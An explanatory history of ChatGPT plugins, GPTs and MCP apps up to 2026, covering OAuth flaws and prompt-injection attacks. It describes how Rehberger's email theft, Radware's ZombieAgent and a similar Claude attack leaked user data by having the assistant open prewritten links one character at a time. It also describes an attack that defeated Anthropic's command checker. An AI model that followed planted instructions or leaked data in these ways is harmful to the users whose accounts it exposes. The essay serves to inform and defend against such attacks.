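The best-documented flaws in the store were in how users connected plugins to their accounts, and had little to do with language models. *Security Flaws within ChatGPT Ecosystem Allowed Access to Accounts On Third-Party Websites* (Carmel, 2024) describes the flaws found by Salt Labs, the research team of the security company Salt Security. When a user installed a plugin that required a login, the plugin's website sent a secret code to ChatGPT through the user's browser. Anyone who had the code could use the plugin as that user.

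ChatGPT did not properly check that the person submitting an OAuth code had started the installation. An attacker could therefore send someone a link that installed a plugin of the attacker's choice with one click. OAuth's standard protection against this is a random value that ties the end of a login to its beginning. ChatGPT included such a value, but an attacker could guess it.

PluginLab, a toolkit for building plugins, had a worse fault. Its server issued login codes without checking who was requesting them. The fault affected dozens of plugins, including AskTheCode, which answered questions about a user's code on GitHub. An attacker who knew a user's email address could get into that user's AskTheCode account and read their private code without the victim clicking on anything.

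Several other plugins, including one from Kesem AI, did not check where they were sending the code. If a user followed a doctored link, the code went to the attacker.

Salt Labs notified OpenAI in July 2023 and the other two companies that September. It published its account on 13 March 2024, after all three had fixed the flaws. Salt Security (2024) said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws, and PluginLab said its investigation had found no compromised data. The flaws were real, though Salt sells API protection and so has an interest in publicizing flaws like these.

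They were also ordinary mistakes that website developers have made for years. The known remedies are to use a random value, check who is making the request, and check the destination, respectively. Once a developer fixes the flaw, a tester can confirm that the attack no longer works. The model played no part in the PluginLab attack, and Carmel notes that the attacker could have contacted the plugin without using ChatGPT. Most of Ren's findings are of the same kind.

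Prompt injection has a different cause from the login flaws Salt found. In Rehberger's email attack, every login worked correctly, but the model followed a stranger's instructions. No missing check explains this, so OpenAI had no single line of code to correct. Salt's flaws, including the one that exposed AskTheCode accounts, were a separate problem, and fixing either problem would not have fixed the other.

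An attacker could, however, combine the login flaw in ChatGPT's plugin installation with the model's tendency to follow plugin descriptions. In Carmel's account, the attacker writes a plugin whose instructions have ChatGPT forward the user's messages, then uses the flaw to install it in the victim's account.

### Remedies and what they would cost

Iqbal and colleagues proposed that platforms borrow protections from phones and web browsers, such as a permission system that limits each plugin to the data and functions the user has allowed. This would have helped with plugins that requested too much access. In Ren's sample, nearly half of the plugins that used OAuth did not specify what access they were requesting, and about 13% requested access to everything the service offered.

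Narrower permissions protect users better than broad ones, but they interrupt users with more questions when they just want a task done. The right permission also depends on the task. Someone might want a travel plugin to know their date of birth when booking, but not when browsing. Iqbal's team thought it would be hard to design a consent screen that captured such differences.

They also proposed running each plugin in its own sandbox and letting information pass between plugins only under fixed rules. A flight plugin could then give a hotel plugin the dates and the city without exposing the rest of the conversation. This would have contained AMZPRO and put a barrier between WebPilot and the mailbox in Rehberger's attack. It would not protect a user whose email plugin can both read a hostile message and send replies, because everything the attacker needs is inside one sandbox.

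Isolation would also remove part of plugins' appeal, since ChatGPT could combine them in ways no developer had planned. Fixed rules require someone to decide beforehand what may pass between plugins, and an unusual request will either fail or need the user's approval.

Third, the researchers suggested that OpenAI host the plugins' code itself so that it could review every update before users received it. OpenAI threatened to remove plugins that changed after approval, but it had no control over code on the developers' servers. Developers and users would then have to wait for approval of even a small bug fix. Hosting would also be awkward for a company like Expedia, whose plugin is useful only because it connects to the company's large, constantly changing database. Even if OpenAI reviewed the code that fetches hotel listings, it could not review every listing in advance.

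## 2023 to 2026: weak demand, closure and what replaced the plugins

OpenAI had little commercial reason to rebuild the plugin system as Iqbal's team had proposed, because plugins weren't catching on. The launch had raised hopes of a new app store. Yan, Wan and colleagues (2024) say in *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem* that the success of Android's apps inspired OpenAI's store. But people use their phone apps repeatedly, and few plugins seem to have been used that way.

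Willison, a sympathetic user who had built a plugin himself, wrote on 8 June 2023 that he used browsing and code interpreter daily but had not kept using any of the third-party plugins.

He was responding to a remark attributed to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that plugins did not yet have product-market fit, meaning that not enough people wanted them. The remark came from a blog post by the software company Humanloop, which took the post down at OpenAI's request, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs*. The remark is second-hand, but it fits what OpenAI did next.

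Willison also quoted Matt Rickard's explanation that chat was the wrong interface for plugins. People who know what they want can usually get it with a few clicks on a website, while those who don't will find it hard to steer the model towards it by typing. This argument is persuasive for flights and groceries, where companies have spent years refining their websites. It is less persuasive for tasks that combine several services, or for Wolfram's plugin, since no set of buttons covers every calculation a person might ask for.

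Finding a good plugin in the alphabetical store was also tedious. Yan and colleagues sorted the 1,038 plugins they found into 21 categories, and more than half fell into just five: data and research, tools, business, developer and code, and entertainment. A user looking for help with data had over a hundred plugins to choose from. Users then had to switch on their installed plugins for each conversation, and MIT Sloan's guide warned that ChatGPT might not use them even then. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published usage figures that would show which of these problems mattered most.

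### Browsing and code interpreter become built-in

The two tools Willison used every day fared better. OpenAI suspended browsing in July 2023 after finding that it could reproduce a page's full text on request. Until OpenAI restored it that autumn, people who wanted ChatGPT to read a web page had to rely on third-party plugins such as WebPilot. Analytics India Magazine's *Did OpenAI Just Kill Plugins?* reported the view that browsing's return had made many of those plugins redundant.

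OpenAI did the same to developers whose products let people ask questions about a PDF when it added PDF analysis to ChatGPT. Gizmodo quotes Altman advising developers not to build "a thin wrapper on top of OpenAI" and warning that the company would add the obvious features over time.

By May 2024, creators of custom GPTs could add the browsing and code interpreter tools by ticking a box. Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2024), in *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, found browsing in 92% of the roughly 119,000 GPTs they collected and code interpreter in 53%. OpenAI ticked the browsing box by default, which partly explains the 92% figure.

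These tools also suited chat better than most plugins did. A browser can open almost any page and a Python program can process almost any file, so it makes sense to leave both switched on. A plugin for one travel company is useful only when the user is planning a trip and wants that company's prices.

### From plugins to custom GPTs

OpenAI introduced custom GPTs at its first developer conference, on 6 November 2023. People could make one without writing code, by telling ChatGPT what they wanted. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI removed plugins from ChatGPT's home screen the same day. It also stopped accepting new plugins that month. According to Vumetric's *OpenAI confirms it's not killing off ChatGPT plugins for now* (2023), Logan Kilpatrick, OpenAI's head of developer relations, hinted that plugins would eventually turn into actions, which connect a GPT to an outside API.

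Just before Christmas, OpenAI emailed plugin developers and asked them to turn their plugins into GPTs. Several posted "RIP Plugins" in reply. Kilpatrick told one of them that plugins weren't going away "yet".

Some developers complained online that plugins were better than GPTs. Their tools were no longer available in a user's ordinary conversations, where ChatGPT had been able to combine one developer's plugin with another's. Users now had to open a particular GPT, whose creator had already decided which tools it could use. Developers could still run their own code, because a GPT could call their server through an action.

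The GPT Store opened on 10 January 2024. From 19 March, users could no longer install plugins or start new conversations with them, and existing conversations ended on 9 April, according to the forum notice *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*. OpenAI said it had used feedback on plugins to create GPTs, and was closing the plugin beta because so many users and builders had adopted GPTs. It didn't mention security. Gizmodo suggested that security concerns might have been part of the reason, but offered no evidence from inside the company.

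OpenAI supported its decision by comparing the plugin store, which had a little more than 1,000 plugins, with the GPT Store, which already had hundreds of thousands of GPTs. The two counts are not directly comparable, because a plugin needed a working server, an API and OpenAI's approval, but a GPT could be a paragraph of instructions typed in a few minutes.

A fairer comparison would count only the GPTs that connected to an outside API, as every plugin did. In the sample that Wu and colleagues collected, 4.6% of GPTs, or about 5,500, had an action, and there were 4,592 different actions among them. That is still several times the number of plugins, so actions did attract developers. But the lead is much smaller than it is in OpenAI's figures, and neither count measures how often people used these products.

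Many plugins reappeared as GPTs. Yan and colleagues searched an index of GPTs for the names of all 1,038 plugins and used software to compare the icons. They found 417 of the plugins, or 40%, in the GPT Store. For 70 of these, they sent the same requests to the plugin's server and to the GPT and got essentially the same results, which is good evidence that both used the same API. The other matches are less certain, since another developer could have copied the name and icon. The search could also have missed plugins that returned under new names.

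### What actions kept from plugins

An action worked much like a plugin call. The developer still described an API partly in plain English, and the model still decided when to call it and what to send. Wu and colleagues note that if a GPT had several actions, the actions' descriptions shared one context.

Plugin users could put any three plugins together, including pairs that no developer had tested, whereas a GPT's creator chose its actions and wrote the instructions for using them. This could have made dangerous combinations rarer, but 83% of the actions came from third parties. The two most common third-party actions were from WebPilot and Zapier, the services Rehberger had used to steal an email in 2023. Each appeared in about 6% of the GPTs that had actions. Wu and colleagues don't report how many GPTs had both, but a GPT with Zapier's action and OpenAI's own browser could also read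 strangers' text and reach private accounts.

They were mainly interested in the data that actions collected. One of them, Iqbal, had led the earlier survey of plugins. They gathered GPTs from 13 sources, mostly unofficial directories, and used a language model to sort the data each action requested into 145 types. A manual check found that about 92% of the model's labels were correct. Half the actions requested at least five types of data, and a fifth requested ten or more.

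One GPT, Healthy Chef, suggested recipes from the ingredients a user had at home. Its recipe action received only those ingredients and the user's dietary preferences, but an advertising action that the creator had added received the user's whole request, including details about their health. Plugins had the same weakness, as when ChatGPT sent a user's medical problems to Magic, but Healthy Chef's creator had a financial reason to include the extra service.

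OpenAI prohibited actions from collecting passwords and similar credentials, yet 9.1% of the GPTs with actions requested credentials. Most of these requests were for API keys, which let one program use another service, and only 0.7% of the GPTs requested passwords. This is less alarming than the 9.1% figure alone suggests, but it still shows that OpenAI failed to enforce its rule.

Only 5.8% of actions clearly disclosed all the data they collected in their privacy policies. The researchers worked from the data each action requested, so they don't know what its developer stored or did with it. ChatGPT asked users for consent before contacting an outside service, but *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) points out that they usually didn't know why the GPT needed the service or what it would send.

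### The return of the word "plugin"

OpenAI's next set of tools again worked inside ordinary conversations. Connectors let ChatGPT read from services such as Gmail and Google Drive. OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025), published on 6 October, announced the launch of apps, which could also display interactive panels in the chat. That December, the company began accepting apps from outside developers and opened an app directory, according to its *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025). Around the same time, it renamed connectors "apps".

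Apps use the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Drio's *ChatGPT Plugins vs Custom GPTs vs MCP Apps* describes OpenAI's adoption of it as a strategic shift away from building its own system. Under MCP, a developer runs a server that lists tools, with a description of each and the inputs it accepts. The assistant's software gives the list to the model. When the model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, the software sends the request to the server and returns the result to the model.

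MCP works much like plugins did, but the same server can serve any assistant that supports the standard. Timms (2026) says in *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?* that his company's server connects a shared inbox to both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. MCP doesn't solve prompt injection, because a tool's reply still enters the model's context and can contain a stranger's instructions.

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI replaced the app directory with the Plugin Directory. A plugin is now a package that can combine apps with skills, which are reusable instructions for a task. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* gives the example of a plugin that gathers a team's progress from Slack and the project tracker Linear and drafts a weekly update. Some plugins contain only skills and don't connect to anything. The new system shares little with the original plugins except the name and the purpose of extending ChatGPT.

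OpenAI is now retiring custom GPTs too. People with personal accounts can no longer make new ones, and OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date, with extensions to February 2027 for some organisations. According to Pickaxe, which sells a competing product, OpenAI's migration tool turns a GPT's instructions into a skill, but creators must rebuild custom actions themselves. A developer who rebuilt a plugin as an action in 2024 may therefore have to rebuild it again.

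### The lethal trifecta and ZombieAgent

In 2025 Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination that had made Rehberger's email theft possible: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data through an assistant, so removing any one prevents the theft. In Rehberger's 2023 attack, Zapier's plugin gave access to the private email, while WebPilot loaded the hostile page and provided the way to send the data out. The trifecta doesn't cover every danger, since a hijacked assistant could delete files or spend money without sending data out.

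ChatGPT can still have all three when a user connects a mailbox and lets it open web pages. Zvika Babo, a researcher at the security company Radware, showed this with an attack called ZombieAgent. Radware had already found a way to steal data from a Gmail inbox by sending its owner a single email with hidden instructions, and OpenAI responded by preventing ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, Babo got round this by supplying prewritten addresses, each standing for one character, and having ChatGPT spell out the data by opening them in the right order.

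The user only had to ask ChatGPT for ordinary help with their email. Babo also found a way to make the attack persist, so the attacker would receive the user's later conversations. Babo reported the flaw in September 2025, OpenAI fixed it in mid-December, and Radware published it on 8 January 2026.

Rehberger had spelled out "hi" in much the same way two years earlier. Other companies have trouble with the same trick. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul had got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer by having it follow links that spelled them out one letter at a time. Anthropic then stopped Claude's web tool from following links inside the pages it fetched. This is an improvement, but attackers can still look for other routes.

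### OpenAI's defences in 2026

OpenAI no longer suggests that it will eliminate prompt injection. In December 2025 it said that such attacks on AI browsers may never be fully "solved" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) instead proposes limiting the damage when an attack succeeds.

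The article compares ChatGPT to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie successfully, so a sensible employer caps the refunds instead of relying on the worker to spot every lie. OpenAI likewise tries to ensure that ChatGPT never silently takes a dangerous action or sends out sensitive data. If its link check detects that an address would reveal something from the conversation, ChatGPT either shows the user the data and asks for permission, or blocks the request.

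OpenAI also trains its models to resist hostile instructions, and says that most attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses. It gives no overall success rate, but describes one email attack from 2025 that worked half the time in testing. The public evidence is better for a Claude model. Willison reports that about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret by emailing an assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6, and all failed. He took this as a sign that training had made attacks much harder, but still advised against using such a system where a successful attack could cause irreversible damage.

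Organisations can also set limits that don't depend on the model's judgment. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (June 2026) describes how an administrator can restrict an email tool to addresses within the company. A hijacked model then can't use that tool to mail data to an outsider. These controls are for business customers, and OpenAI warns them that it does not vet custom apps built on MCP.

For everyone else, much of the protection depends on when ChatGPT asks for approval. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings, from asking before every action to allowing all of them. Unless another setting overrides this, ChatGPT approves low-risk actions automatically. Riskier ones, such as sending an email or making a purchase, may require confirmation, or ChatGPT may refuse them. This is a clear improvement on 2023, when OpenAI left plugin developers to build the confirmation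 step and didn't reliably check that they had.

But approval works only if people read what they are approving. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a user of the note-taking service Notion complains about having to confirm every update, says they always approve, and asks OpenAI for a way to skip the step. Always approving harmless updates to a project list is reasonable, but it also gets people into the habit of clicking "Allow".

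Anthropic tested how bad this habit can be in a study Willison describes, in which 1,053 paid testers used its programming assistant, Claude Code. At one point the experimenters replaced an approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic says its automatic checker would have blocked 89% of these commands. The company was promoting that checker at the time, and approving code differs from approving an email, but the result is still discouraging for anyone who relies on human confirmation.

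Automatic checks can also fail. In August 2026 Rehberger reported an attack on Anthropic's checker that worked 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the checker blocked it from doing so. The attack relied on a malicious file, and Willison later agreed with a reader that it wasn't prompt injection in the usual sense.

OpenAI's release notes for September 2026 announced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, and tasks that start automatically after an event in a connected app, such as the arrival of a Gmail message. In Rehberger's 2023 attack, the user had to ask ChatGPT to open the hostile page, but with an email-triggered task, a stranger can choose when ChatGPT starts reading by sending a message.

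OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* says such a task pauses if it reaches an action that needs approval. The user must confirm each financial trade through a process that the financial company controls, and no saved permission in ChatGPT can replace that confirmation. Zapier had adopted much the same arrangement for its plugin in 2023.
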